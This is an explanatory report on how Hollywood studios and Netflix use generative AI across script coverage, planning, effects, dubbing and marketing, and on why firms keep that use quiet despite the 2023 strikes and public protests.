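# Hollywood's use of AI in film production, and why protests have not stopped it

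## What did The Economist report, and what lies behind it?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of examples and uses them to produce new images, video, sound or text. American film and television companies now use it in a good deal of their work, three years after writers and actors went on strike partly to limit it. The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*, published on 4 August 2026, mainly argues that the technology has quietly taken on a larger part in "every aspect of film-making", from the first work on a script to the final edit.

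The examples are mostly deals and difficult shots. In March Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI production company led by the actor and director Ben Affleck, for almost $600m. In July Netflix said it had used AI on about 300 titles. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, invested about $75m in the independent studio A24 in June. For the film *Young Washington*, the director Jon Erwin used AI to add a raging torrent over a 50-foot trench, so the actors did not have to perform a risky stunt.

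The Economist contrasted this with the hostility that people in the business express in public. Kane Parsons, who directed A24's hit *Backrooms*, would like to make the technology disappear, and Christopher Nolan calls it a Trojan Horse. In May Amazon MGM approved *Punky Duck*, an AI-supported animated series. Its director gave up the project two days later after receiving death threats. Peter Woodbridge, who wrote a book on AI and entertainment, told The Economist that many studios now follow a "don't ask, don't tell" approach.

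### The companies, the guilds and the stages of a film

Most people still associate Hollywood with five old studios: Disney, Warner Bros, Universal, Paramount and Sony. Netflix, Amazon and Apple came to film-making through streaming, but the line between studio and streamer has blurred now that Amazon owns MGM and Disney runs its own streaming services. All these companies bargain jointly with the unions through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Smaller independents such as A24 are not counted among the majors.

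Hollywood's unions are called guilds. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, the Directors Guild directors, and SAG-AFTRA actors and other performers. Many of the crew who handle cameras, sound, costumes and lighting belong to another union, IATSE. According to *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026), IATSE accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as they don't lose their jobs to it.

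A film goes through roughly five stages. In development, a producer finds an idea, hires writers and looks for money. In planning, the director and the heads of department cast the parts, choose locations, and draw up a budget and a schedule. They may also make a previsualisation, a rough moving version of a scene, to plan the shots. During filming, the crew sends each day's unedited footage, called dailies, to the editor and producers. Post-production includes all later work on the footage, such as editing, sound, colour and visual effects (VFX), which are images that artists create or alter by computer and combine with what the camera recorded. Release includes trailers, dubbing, marketing and delivery to cinemas and streaming services.

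These stages employ different people, so it matters which stage someone means by "AI in film-making". Screenwriters worry about tools that draft dialogue, but those tools may never affect lighting technicians. A tool that generates backgrounds may take work from set builders without affecting screenwriters.

### What generative AI adds to older effects

Computers have altered film images for decades. In the older method, an artist builds a digital version of what the audience will see. To show a collapsing building, the artist makes a three-dimensional model, adds surface textures and virtual lights, and simulates how the masonry breaks. Software then calculates, frame by frame, what a camera would record. The work is slow, but the artist can go back and adjust details as small as the position of one brick.

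Developers train a generative video model on a very large number of images and clips, usually with captions. In the most common method, diffusion, they add random noise to these examples and train the model to predict the noise, so that software can subtract it. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided at each step by a written prompt, a still picture or existing footage, until the result looks like plausible film of what the user asked for.

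The user gets a finished-looking shot in minutes without modelling anything, but has less control over its details, and running the software again from different noise produces a different shot. For example, Eline van der Velden, who created the AI-generated actor Tilly Norwood, guided The Economist through making a ten-second clip of British police arresting the character. The software took four minutes, but van der Velden said a professional clip would have needed more takes.

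Film-makers also combine the technology with real performances. Crews have usually put actors in invented places by filming them in front of a green screen and replacing the green later. They have used suits that record movement to give actors invented bodies. AFP's report *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (22 July 2026) describes a process that needs neither. Erwin's company and the AI firm Luma film actors naturally and then surround them with an AI-generated world. The backdrop can be ready minutes after a take, so the director can look at it and shoot again.

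Some of what companies call AI is not generative in this sense. The Economist's examples include software that converts horizontal video to vertical for phones, which can mostly mean choosing which part of the picture to keep.

### The strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild went on strike on 2 May 2023 for 148 days. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, followed on 14 July for 118 days, so for about eleven weeks neither writers nor actors were working under Hollywood's main contracts. More than 11,500 writers could return to work on 27 September, according to Axios' *Writers strike officially over, ending second-longest walkout in WGA history* (2023). The actors' strike ended in November. Their union represented some 160,000 people, according to *Hollywood actors tentatively agree to new contract with studios* (Buckley, 2023).

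AI was one of many issues in the 2023 writers' strike. The chart of proposals and offers that the WGA (2023) drew up just before the strike lists minimum pay, staffing, streaming residuals (further payments to writers when audiences keep watching their work) and much else before AI. The guild estimated that its proposals would gain writers about $429m a year and the studios' offer about $86m.

The writers wanted to ban AI from writing or rewriting scripts, or supplying source material, on any project under the guild's contract. They also wanted to bar anyone from using their scripts to train AI. The AMPTP rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

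Three days later the AMPTP (2023) explained its position. It argued that writers themselves wanted to use AI without changing how the guild's system awards credit, and that this was complicated because AI material cannot be copyrighted. It added that the existing contract already counted only a person as a writer, so AI-generated text could not earn a writing credit. This was a fair answer on credit, but it did not address training or settle whether a studio could give a writer an AI-generated draft to polish.

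The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, wanted informed consent and fair pay whenever a company made a digital replica (a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice) or used AI to change a performance substantially. In *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), the union accused the companies of wanting to scan background actors (extras), pay them for half a day, and use their likenesses for any purpose forever. It said the companies also wanted to change principal actors' dialogue and create new scenes without informed consent, and to train AI systems on performances without paying for them.

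The companies called the claim about background actors false. According to AMPTP's *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), their offer let a company use such a replica only in the film for which it had hired the actor. Any other use required the actor's consent and a negotiated payment. AMPTP's longer *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* adds that a company could not make a replica without the performer's written consent and a description of its intended use.

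It is hard to say who was right. The union was paraphrasing its opponents' position to rally members, and its details varied. In writing, the union put the figure at half a day's pay, but The Express Tribune reported that its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said one day's pay at a press conference. The AMPTP's denial covered only replicas of background actors, not the charge about training. Both strikes ended in contracts with rules on AI.

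### How good the evidence is

The Economist's journalists talked to people in the business, watched one demonstration, and drew on company statements and remarks made elsewhere. Their article is useful reporting, but it is not a survey, because they did not sample productions or count shots.

Eleven people give a view in the article, and at least five of them make, sell or finance AI tools: van der Velden; Ted Sarandos, co-chief of Netflix; Samira Panah Bakhtiar, an executive at Amazon's cloud-computing business; Jonathan Verk, whose start-up uses AI to cut old series into clips for social media; and Erwin. The Economist introduced Erwin only as a director, but AFP reported, in a story that The Standard in Hong Kong also carried, that his production company had set up a joint venture with Luma in April.

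No guild official is among the eleven, which is odd in an article that begins with the strikes. The Economist relied on Alexandra Shannon of Creative Artists Agency to describe how actors feel now. She says that clients who once worried about protecting their likenesses are now excited by the opportunities, given consent, controls and compensation. Her agency represents many of the biggest stars, who have the power to insist on such terms. Nobody in the article speaks for the background actors at the centre of the 2023 row over scanning, who may well see things differently.

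The Economist also treats the two critics slightly worse than the enthusiasts, giving each one sentence. Shortening Parsons's quotation changed its meaning a little. The fuller quotation in Fortune (2026) concerns generative AI specifically, and Parsons said only that he "probably" would get rid of it.

None of this makes the main claim false. Netflix did buy InterPositive, and anyone can see the AI shots in *Young Washington*. But people who sell AI have reason to exaggerate how good it is and how many others use it. The Economist itself suggested that Amazon may promote AI in Hollywood partly because video tools need so much of the computing power that Amazon sells.

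The article's examples do not support the phrase "every aspect". It describes effects shots, battle scenes and clips for phones, which belong to post-production and release, but gives no example of AI helping to develop a script or plan a production. Those uses may still be common.

Four other outlets quickly republished or summarised the story, but all of them rely on The Economist's reporting. The Nightly, an Australian news site, carries the full text, and Hindustan Times republished it the following day as *Hollywood is entering its AI era* (2026). Stenlund (2026) summarised it for the Swedish site Dagens PS in *Hollywood har gått in i AI-eran*, which opens by saying, in effect, that protests don't work in the film industry. That claim is stronger than anything The Economist wrote, and the fate of *Punky Duck* counts against it. A Russian summary at Profile.ru, Галкин (2026), in *Голливуд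 негласно внедряет ИИ-технологии в производство фильмов, утверждает The Economist*, wrongly places the strikes in the previous year.

AFP's article is a separate piece of work, but it covers the same purchase by Netflix and the same investment in A24, and it also relies on Erwin and Sarandos. AFP found Hollywood weaving AI into productions "more and more openly", while The Economist said this was happening "quietly". Both can be right about different companies. Netflix talks about its use of AI when it presents its results to investors, whereas the five old studios, in AFP's account, have officially stayed on the sidelines.

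The idea of hidden use was not new in August 2026. *Everyone Is Already Using AI (and Hiding It)* (Shapiro, 2025) made the same case in New York magazine more than a year earlier, when nearly 100 AI studios were already operating in Hollywood. At least two dozen well-known creative figures did not respond when Vanity Fair asked about their own use of AI for *The Elephant in the Room* (2025), and a major producer who was optimistic about AI refused to speak on the record for fear of a backlash. The producer's fear is decent evidence of a taboo, but the others' silence is weaker evidence because famous people ignore reporters for many reasons.

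The Los Angeles Times provides a better check, a count of job adverts. In late June 2026, nearly 30 of 250 openings at the main studios involved AI, according to Bahamonde (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza*. According to extracts from the newspaper's article in Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies*, Disney, Netflix and Amazon wanted people for creative work such as visual effects, animation, sound and dubbing. Disney, at least, was therefore involved in practice. The adverts from Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros and Sony pointed to marketing, distribution and audience analysis.

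Job adverts show that studios plan to hire, but don't show that they have used AI in a finished film, and some of Disney's jobs involved protecting its work against piracy. Still, the adverts are harder to dismiss than an interview with someone selling software, because studios write them to recruit staff rather than for publicity. None of the jobs involved building AI that writes scripts or creating AI actors.

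## How many productions use AI, and how much of that use is disclosed?

The best count comes from Netflix and covers only its own titles. In a 16 July 2026 letter to shareholders, Netflix (2026) reported that productions had used generative AI in roughly 300 of its titles that year, more in post-production than at any other stage.

Companies seldom make up numbers in shareholder letters, because shareholders can sue over them. But Netflix had a reason to count generously, because investors wanted to know what its spending on InterPositive was getting them. On a call the same day, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked about early lessons from the purchase and whether AI could affect Netflix's $20bn content budget. Ted Sarandos cited the 300 titles as part of the answer (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Netflix, Inc. FQ2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

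### What counts as one of the 300

Netflix did not say what it counted as AI use. It referred to "GenAI workflows", and Sarandos told investors that film-makers use the tools for set references, previsualisation and shot planning as well as for VFX. A production that generated a picture of a kitchen to show the carpenters building the real one could count the same towards the total as a production that generated a battle for the finished episode, although only the second would show viewers AI images.

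The emphasis on post-production suggests that a good deal of the AI output reaches the screen. But Netflix was describing where the work is concentrated, and a few dozen effects-heavy productions could account for much of it while the rest used AI for little more than sketches. A "title" may also mean one season rather than a whole series, since Netflix lists the fifth season of *Rosario Tijeras* separately when it gives viewing figures by title elsewhere in the letter.

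The only indication of how much of a title AI might affect comes from Sarandos, who said that the documentary series *The American Experiment* has 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage" but did not give the running time. "Enhanced" could cover both camera footage that software altered and images that software generated entirely.

Netflix also left out the total number of titles worked on in the period, so any percentage based on the 300 relies on a guess. The share that used generative AI would be half if the total were 600 and a tenth if it were 3,000.

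Reporters have disagreed about the period too. Netflix wrote "In 2026" in its shareholder letter, and Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, took that to mean the first half of the year, which is close enough for a letter sent in mid-July. In October Sung Q Lee, Netflix's senior director of production for Asia-Pacific, repeated the figure of "about 300" at the Busan film festival in South Korea. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*, which relied on The Hollywood Reporter, spread those titles over "the past few years" and said all of them had already come out. The shareholder letter is the better source on both points, because it dates the AI use to 2026, and a series that an effects team worked on in the spring may not have come out by the summer.

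Lee gave the same number three months later, even though Netflix had told shareholders that use was growing quickly. Most likely, Lee was repeating the July figure and Netflix had not counted again.

None of this generalizes to Hollywood as a whole. Netflix produces films and series in more than 50 countries, including some where few crews work under American guild contracts, and it has been much more enthusiastic about AI in public than the five older studios.

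### Which titles Netflix has named

In its July letter, Netflix names three of the roughly 300 productions: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil, and *The American Experiment*. None of the three is an American drama or comedy, the kind of production the striking writers and actors mostly work on. Netflix did name an American comedy in October 2025, when it told shareholders that the makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* had used generative AI to make characters look younger in a flashback.

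Viewers tend to learn late and second-hand that a production used AI. Netflix released the Argentine series *The Eternaut* in April 2025, and in July Sarandos told investors that AI had helped to make one of its effects sequences. Someone who had watched it in the spring would have learnt this only by following the company's financial results or reading news coverage of them.

Netflix has also described its use of AI differently to different audiences. In May 2026 Cartoon Brew, the animation news site for which Lang writes, reported that job adverts for a Netflix venture called INKubator described it as a "creative-led, GenAI-native animation studio". After the story ran, Netflix called INKubator an "artist-led animation incubator" and stressed that films from Netflix Animation Studios would keep to traditional techniques. Lang suggests that the 300 titles may make some people doubt that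 promise, but they are weak grounds for doubt because Netflix did not identify any of them as animated.

### Why people keep quiet

A single shot can illustrate Peter Woodbridge's phrase "don't ask, don't tell", which The Economist quoted. Suppose a studio hires a production company, which hires an effects firm, which gives the shot to an artist. The artist uses a generative tool to remove a lamp post from a street meant to be medieval. At this point the artist may be the only person who knows that AI was used.

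The artist might not mention using AI because the client has banned staff from uploading footage to outside software, or because colleagues regard such tools as a betrayal. The effects firm has a commercial reason to keep quiet, since a client that was quoted three days' work will want a discount next time if it learns that the job took an afternoon.

Producers have to keep actors and crew on their side, and later perhaps awards voters. The producer who would not speak to Vanity Fair on the record was worried about a backlash from these groups. Studio lawyers worry about whether anyone can own a generated image and what material the developer used to train the software. A studio that asks its suppliers about AI may have to act on the answer, whereas if it doesn't ask, its publicists can truthfully say they know of no AI in the film.

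The guilds mostly know what companies tell them about AI use. Under the writers' 2023 contract, a company must tell a writer if material it hands over came from AI, but this doesn't help anyone find out whether AI made a visual detail such as a lamp post. Viewers know the least, because they have only the credits, which list people and firms and rarely mention software.

All this explains why people might hide AI use, but not how often they do. New York magazine's 2025 investigation of hidden use, published on its website Vulture, has the same limitation. Interviews can establish that concealment happens, but they can't measure how common it is, because people who hide their AI use well won't be counted.

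The fear of a backlash is reasonable. When Netflix's Japanese arm released the short animation *The Dog & the Boy* in 2023, it announced that software had generated the backgrounds and credited the background design to "AI (+Human)". Many artists and anime fans were furious. At Busan, Lee gave only a number, without titles, and The A.V. Club still responded with an article about the "creeping scourge" of AI. A list of titles would have let critics complain about 300 specific films and series, and their makers would have had to respond.

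Lee and the Korean director Kang Yun-sung, who shared the stage, suggested that the fuss about AI comes mainly from Hollywood. Both were promoting the technology at a Netflix event, so they are not neutral judges of opinion in Asia. But if film-makers there find it easier to talk about AI, the titles that companies choose to name will give a distorted picture of where they use it.

### The accents in *The Brutalist*

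Brady Corbet's film *The Brutalist* shows what can happen when someone discloses a production's use of AI. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones play a Hungarian couple who emigrate to America, and they speak some of their lines in Hungarian. In January 2025 the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, explained to RedShark News, a technical trade site, how the production had corrected their pronunciation.

Jancsó, a native speaker, did not want people in Hungary to notice anything wrong with the Hungarian. The actors had worked with a dialect coach, but some sounds are very hard for English speakers. The production first asked the actors to re-record the difficult parts, and then tried using other actors, which didn't work. It then turned to Respeecher, a Ukrainian company whose software converts one person's speech into another person's voice. Brody and Jones recorded samples of their voices, and Jancsó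 spoke some of the difficult sounds. The software converted those sounds into the actors' voices, and the editors added them to the dialogue. Jancsó said an editor could do the same by hand with ordinary sound software, but that the film had too much Hungarian to finish in time.

The interview caused an uproar during Oscar season, when Brody was a favourite for best actor. Some critics asked whether voters could fairly reward a performance if software had altered its pronunciation. Corbet replied that the performances were entirely the actors' own and that the editors had changed only certain vowels and letters, none of them in the English dialogue.

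People also argued about some architectural images near the end of the film. Jancsó had said the production used generative AI there. Corbet said production designer Judy Becker and her team had not used AI to create or alter any buildings, and that artists had drawn all the images by hand. He added that the editors had made some pictures for a video in the background of one shot, deliberately making them look like poor computer graphics from about 1980. These statements are hard to reconcile fully, and an outsider can't check them against the film.

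The use of AI was modest, since editors have long replaced bad syllables with better ones and the actors took part. But it became public through an interview rather than a disclosure rule. The film premiered in Venice in September 2024, and audiences heard the altered Hungarian for four months before an editor who thought the industry should discuss AI openly mentioned it. Brody still won the Oscar, and the film won two more. This is only one case, and nobody knows how many votes the film lost over the controversy, but it suggests that producers may overestimate the penalty if a small AI correction is discovered.

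### Who has to tell whom

In August 2025, Netflix issued guidance telling its production partners to inform their Netflix contact of any intended use of generative AI. Telling the contact may be enough if the partner can confirm that the use meets several conditions, including that the output will not closely copy anyone else's protected work, that the tool will not store the production's material or train on it, and that the generated material is temporary and will not appear in the finished film. Partners need written approval to put generated material in the finished film, or to use a performer's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property.

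Netflix may well have arrived at its 300 titles this way, since its letter attributes the growth in use to "our creative partners". If so, the count misses any use those partners don't report, and it could rise simply because more of them report their use. The guidance also warns partners against misleading viewers about what is real, but it does not require them or Netflix to tell viewers that a title contains AI.

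The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, had an optional form for declaring AI use at the time of the *Brutalist* row. The trade press reported that it was considering making disclosure compulsory, but it decided against that. In April 2025 it announced that generative AI would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. Because disclosure remained optional, voters may have to judge this without knowing how a film used AI.

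In May 2026 the Academy tightened its rules for the Oscars presented in 2027. A role is now eligible for an acting award only if a human demonstrably performed it, with that person's consent, and screenplays must have human authors. If questions arise about a film, the Academy can ask its makers about their use of AI and about human authorship. They have to answer, but they don't have to volunteer anything, and their answers need not be made public. The Television Academy, which runs the Emmys, has also reserved the right to ask about AI use. It isn't clear that either rule would have caught the AI changes to Brody's Hungarian vowels, since he did perform the role.

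American disclosure laws have so far applied more to advertisements than to films. Since June 2026 New York has required advertisers to disclose when an advert contains a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that looks like a human actor but isn't a copy of an identifiable one. The law exempts adverts for films and television programmes if the character appears in the advert much as it does in the work itself. A studio can therefore use a synthetic performer in both a film and its trailer without a label.

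The European Union's AI Act gives viewers a narrow right to know when AI has been used. It applies to firms outside the EU, including American ones, when people in the EU use what their AI systems produce. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deepfake" has had to disclose that the material is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Fines can reach €15m or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

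Legislators softened the duty for evidently artistic or fictional works. A company only has to disclose that such material exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment, so a line in the credits might be enough. The company doesn't have to label the shot or explain which tool made it.

Much of what film-makers do with AI may fall outside the definition. An invented city on another planet, for example, resembles no existing place. A battle from before the invention of film is harder to classify, because it may closely resemble a real event, but no sensible viewer will mistake it for real footage. Altered dialogue in a real actor's voice seems more likely to meet the definition, but lawyers could still dispute whether correcting a few vowels makes a performance falsely appear authentic, and whether the studio or the effects firm that ran the software must disclose it.

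The Act also requires the developers of generators to mark their output so that other software can detect it. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to give developers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially change the user's material, are exempt, and this exemption could cover much routine post-production. Ordinary viewers cannot read the marks. A mark may also be lost when an artist blends a generated river into filmed footage, adjusts the colour and compresses the result for streaming.

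## How is AI used in writing, planning, editing, dubbing and marketing?

Disclosure rules cover what audiences see and hear, but much of the AI work in film-making leaves nothing in the finished film to label. A studio can use AI to summarise scripts or search its archive and still truthfully say that every frame came from a camera. The Economist gave no examples of AI use in script development or production planning, but some exist. The evidence is much better for some tasks than for others.

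### Reading and assessing scripts

Studios and agencies receive more scripts than their executives can read, so they pay story analysts, also called script readers, to read them first. Helen Truong, an analyst at Sony, says in CineMontage's *What's The Story?* that "story analysts are the first audience to see a script". The analyst writes a report, known as coverage, that contains a one-sentence description of the story (a logline), a plot summary, and notes on whether the script is good.

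AI coverage tools produce the same kind of report from the script. Very small teams make most of these tools by adding a screenplay interface to a general language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, according to Variety's *AI Vs. Script Readers* (2025), a podcast interview with its reporter Gene Maddaus. Agents and assistants at the talent agency WME use a tool called ScriptSense to sort submissions and track clients' work, according to a Variety article quoted in RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025).

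Producers use these tools too. Erik Barmack, who used to run Netflix's international originals, now has a small production company that puts about ten scripts a week through AI. In *AI Script Coverage*, an early column for the trade newsletter The Ankler, he estimates that this saves three hours a script, or about 1,500 hours a year. He adds that many large production companies do the same. In October 2025, Maddaus found formal use at agencies, independent producers and similar companies, but none at the major studios. AI firms told him that some story analysts were using the tools secretly, but those firms would like that to be true.

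The Editors Guild, which represents full-time story analysts, tested several of these programs against human readers. The software wrote loglines as well as people did, and its summaries were passable. It failed at writing notes, which require judging whether a script offers anything new. The guild has an obvious interest in that result, but the test is more believable because the readers also conceded that the software was good at part of their job.

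TheWrap's journalists ran a cruder test in 2026 on Quilty, a new tool that analyses a script for $49.99. They submitted the screenplays of four films whose outcomes they already knew.

| Film | Quilty score | Suggested budget | Actual budget | Box office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Christy* | 71 | $12m | $15m | $2.3m |
| *Barbie* | 70 | $145m | $130m–145m | $1.44bn |
| *Sinners* | 69 | $65m | $100m | $369m |
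| *Die Hard* | 63 | $120m | $28m (in 1988) | over $140m |

TheWrap mocked the software for ranking a flop first. But the top three scores are so close that their order means little, and the more serious problem is that the software gave *Christy* and *Barbie* nearly the same score. Quilty's report also called the dialogue in *Sinners*, which won an Oscar for its script, "clunky".

TheWrap found the budget breakdowns more useful. The figure for *Barbie* is less impressive than it looks, because a language model has probably been trained on a great deal of text about that film. Quilty's co-founder said the system removes identifying information before it assesses a script, but a model could easily recognise a story about Barbie and Ken without the title page.

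The makers of such tools claim much larger savings than Barmack does. In Dell's *Speed Read AI Drives the Future of Script Reading*, the head of business development at Speed Read AI says a customer reported that eight hours' work now takes about five minutes. Someone could plausibly read a summary in that time, but that isn't the same work as reading the script.

### Drafting and research

There is much less evidence that studios use AI to write scripts, which the writers' contract restricts. The Writers Guild has met every major studio individually to discuss AI, as its 2023 contract requires. According to Written By, the guild's magazine, the guild has seen no evidence that studios generate written material with AI or give writers AI-generated material to work on. This is fairly good evidence about formal assignments, because a writer who received an AI draft would have good reason to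 complain. It reveals little about writers' private use of AI, such as asking a chatbot how a mortuary worked in the 1950s before writing the scene alone, because they would have no reason to report it.

The magazine also warns that when a writer pitches an idea over Zoom, AI transcription can leave the company with a written version it hasn't paid for. The guild tells members to refuse consent. Barmack, a producer, uses AI to make notes to writers sound less rude. A later column in The Ankler describes software that checks within minutes whether a writer has followed such notes.

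Some companies sell software for drafting scripts. The founders of Screenburn promise scripts within hours, according to C21Media's *Writing 'due an AI update' say co-creators of AI screenwriting tool Screenburn* (2026). Deadline reported in December that more than 600 writers and five studios making microdramas (serials with very short episodes for phones) had tried a test version. Myers (2026) was unimpressed, pointing out in the screenwriting blog post *AI-AI-GO!* that the two branches of the Writers Guild have 21,000 members. The 600 writers may not belong to the guild, and having tried the program does not mean they have sold a script written with it.

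### Schedules, budgets and storyboards

Once a company decides to make a film, an assistant director breaks the script down scene by scene, listing the actors, locations, props, stunts and extras. The production then groups scenes that need the same place or actor, whatever their order in the story, and a line producer works out the cost. A language model can extract most of the list from a script, since a scene heading usually gives the place and time of day. But it can't determine what the director wants, since "The army arrives" might mean 12 extras and some smoke or 1,200 digital soldiers.

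Several coverage tools now include casting and planning features, according to The Ankler, but named studio productions that relied on one for their schedule or budget are hard to find. So far, evidence for this use comes mostly from vendors' descriptions and small tests such as TheWrap's.

The use of AI pictures in planning is better documented. Traditionally, a concept artist paints the look of a set or creature, a storyboard artist draws the shots in order, and a previsualisation team animates them with simple computer models. Generative tools can turn a written description, a sketch or a photograph of a location into a picture or short clip. The director and heads of department decide whether it is useful, and the crew then makes the real thing. Errors in the picture, such as a chair with five legs, do no harm at this stage because the crew won't reproduce them.

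The weakness of planning shots with an AI image generator is that it may change the set from one picture to the next, for example by moving a door. A three-dimensional model keeps the layout fixed, so the crew can use it to check whether the camera will fit behind the sofa.

Amazon has confirmed that its studio uses AI to map scenes before filming, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*. Albert Cheng, the head of AI Studios at Amazon MGM, told Axios that people still make the creative decisions. Barmack uses AI more modestly, to generate images for the documents he uses to pitch projects to buyers.

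### Finding footage and making a first cut

Assistant editors watch each day's footage, match the sound to the picture and label each take so that the editor can find it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Elemental Inference that adds some labels automatically, including objects, actions and scene descriptions. Its models include CLIP, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS Elemental Inference*.

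CLIP's developers trained it on captioned pictures until a picture and a sentence about the same thing produced similar lists of numbers. Editors can therefore use it to search footage that nobody has labelled. When an editor types "man running in the rain", the software turns the phrase into numbers and returns the frames whose numbers are closest. The search finds shots of the running man but doesn't identify the take with the best acting.

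Automatic editing has gone furthest in sport. At the 2022 World Cup, Fox's system published 731 recap videos from 61 matches with little human input, according to AWS News Feed's *How FOX teamed up with AWS for AI-powered highlights* (2023), which summarises an AWS post. AWS News Feed's *How FOX fuels innovation with AI on AWS* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Fox was posting condensed 30-minute programmes within seconds of the final whistle.

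These results don't transfer easily to drama. Software can identify a goal in football from the change in score and the roar of the crowd, but a film editor may prefer the take in which an actor hesitates, or hold a shot of someone who is only listening. Software can align takes with the script and save an assistant some tedious work, but there is little public evidence that studios use automatic first cuts of scripted films.

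### Cleaning up dialogue

Sound editors remove traffic, hum and coughs from dialogue recorded during filming. If they can't clean up a line, the actor has to record it again. Steinberg's SpectraLayers Pro 11, which CineMontage covered in 2025, includes AI-assisted tools that separate mixed sounds. Such programs display sound as a picture, with time on the horizontal axis and pitch on the vertical. A trained model estimates how much of the sound at each point belongs to the voice, and the program turns down the rest. The editor then listens for damage, because removing too much can make the voice sound thin or watery.

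Amazon offers similar AI features to Prime Video viewers. They include dialogue enhancement, for people who struggle to hear speech, and audio description, in which a voice explains the action to people who can't see it.

### Subtitles and dubbing

To make subtitles by hand, someone types out the dialogue, times each line and, for a foreign audience, translates it. The translator must often shorten the lines because people speak faster than they read. Speech-recognition software now produces the text and timings, a language model can translate them, and a person corrects names, jokes and lines given to the wrong speaker. *AI and the Present and Future of Content Localization* (Ward, 2026) reports that the use of AI for subtitles and captions has grown significantly in three years as accuracy has improved and costs have fallen.

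To dub a film, a translator normally writes lines that roughly match the original actors' mouth movements, and other actors perform them in a studio. An automatic system transcribes the original dialogue, translates it and generates speech in the new language. If it also clones voices, it uses a sample of the original actor's voice to make the new speech sound like them.

In March 2025 Amazon began a trial of AI-aided dubbing into English and Latin American Spanish on 12 licensed films and series, including *El Cid: La Leyenda*. Translation and dubbing specialists checked the quality. Amazon did not mention cloning the original actors' voices in its announcement. It stressed that the titles would otherwise not have been dubbed, so in that narrow sense the software replaced nobody. But Amazon decides which titles get a human dub, and it could choose AI for more of them as the software improves.

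Amazon took another approach in September 2026 with *Maxton Hall*, a German romance and Prime Video's most-watched international original series. Voice actors recorded the English dialogue, and Amazon used AI and visual effects to change the original actors' mouths to match. A lip-sync model generally redraws the area around the mouth in each frame to fit the new recording, and is designed to preserve the lighting and the angle of the head. Amazon has not explained which system it uses or how much of the work is automatic, according to TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026).

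A reviewer at Stuff, a South African technology site, found the result "surprisingly accurate". Viewers have to choose a version marked "with Lip Sync for English Dub", so they can tell it has been altered, although the label leaves out the word AI. Amazon has offered the feature for the first two seasons, scheduled it for the third on 9 December, and promised it for other, unnamed titles.

### Trailers and other marketing

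Marketing departments write the short descriptions on streaming menus, cut trailers and make clips for social media. Prime Video uses AI to write shorter synopses. Peacock, NBCUniversal's streaming service, has an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen that helps viewers find something to watch.

Trailers need more judgement than synopses. Software can pick out faces, explosions and loud lines in a finished film and give an editor candidate clips. But a trailer made from the most striking moments would often give away the ending, so the editor's main job is to decide what to leave out. Confirmed examples of AI-cut studio trailers are much harder to find than examples of AI-written synopses.

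### Turning a wide scene into a vertical clip

Jonathan Verk's start-up, Social Department, puts clips from old series on social media, where studios compete with YouTube and TikTok. Verk told The Economist that AI is particularly useful for the fiddly job of fitting horizontal pictures to upright phones. The article doesn't name the series, but AWS and Fox Sports have described a similar process in detail.

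People watch roughly 90% of Fox Sports' digital content in vertical formats, according to Streaming Media's *Fox Sports to Deliver Vertical Coverage of FIFA World Cup*. Pennington (2026) reports that Fox built a small control room in 2024 for its digital-only football coverage. Many broadcasters, however, lack the staff to clip and reformat every game by hand.

A wide picture is hard to fit on an upright phone screen. In an example from AWS, the original picture is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and the phone version is 720 wide and 1,280 high. An upright window that uses the full height of the original can be only 405 pixels wide (720 × 9/16), so the software discards more than two-thirds of the picture and enlarges the rest to fill the screen.

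Suppose the clip comes from an old sitcom in which a couple argue across a dinner table. The wife's face is 300 pixels from the left edge and the husband's is 1,000. To find the subject, the software detects the people in each frame, separates them from the background and uses the sound to help interpret the scene. AWS's system combines such clues into a "saliency map", which scores how much each part of the picture matters.

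Next, the software chooses the crop. The faces are 700 pixels apart, so a 405-pixel window can't hold both. If the wife is speaking, the software centres the window on her, from about pixel 98 to 502. In AWS's system, the models supply horizontal and vertical coordinates for every frame. The encoder, which prepares the video for transmission, produces the wide and upright versions together.

Then the wife gets up and walks to the sink. The software's estimate of her position will wobble slightly from frame to frame, and a window that copied every wobble would make the picture shake. A simple remedy is to move the window only a tenth of the remaining distance in each frame. If she shifts by 100 pixels, the window moves 10 pixels, then 9, then about 8, and has covered 65 after ten frames. This steadies the picture, but the window lags behind fast movement. AWS had to adjust its smoothing for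 tennis, where the camera swings quickly from side to side. When the husband replies, a straight cut to him works better than sliding the window across, which would show viewers the table between them.

Finally, an editor checks the clip. The software may stay on the wife because she is talking, even though the joke is the look on her husband's face, so the editor has to move the window by hand. AWS was also still working on ways to replace lettering designed for a wide screen, though editors can add new graphics if they have a copy of the picture without the lettering.

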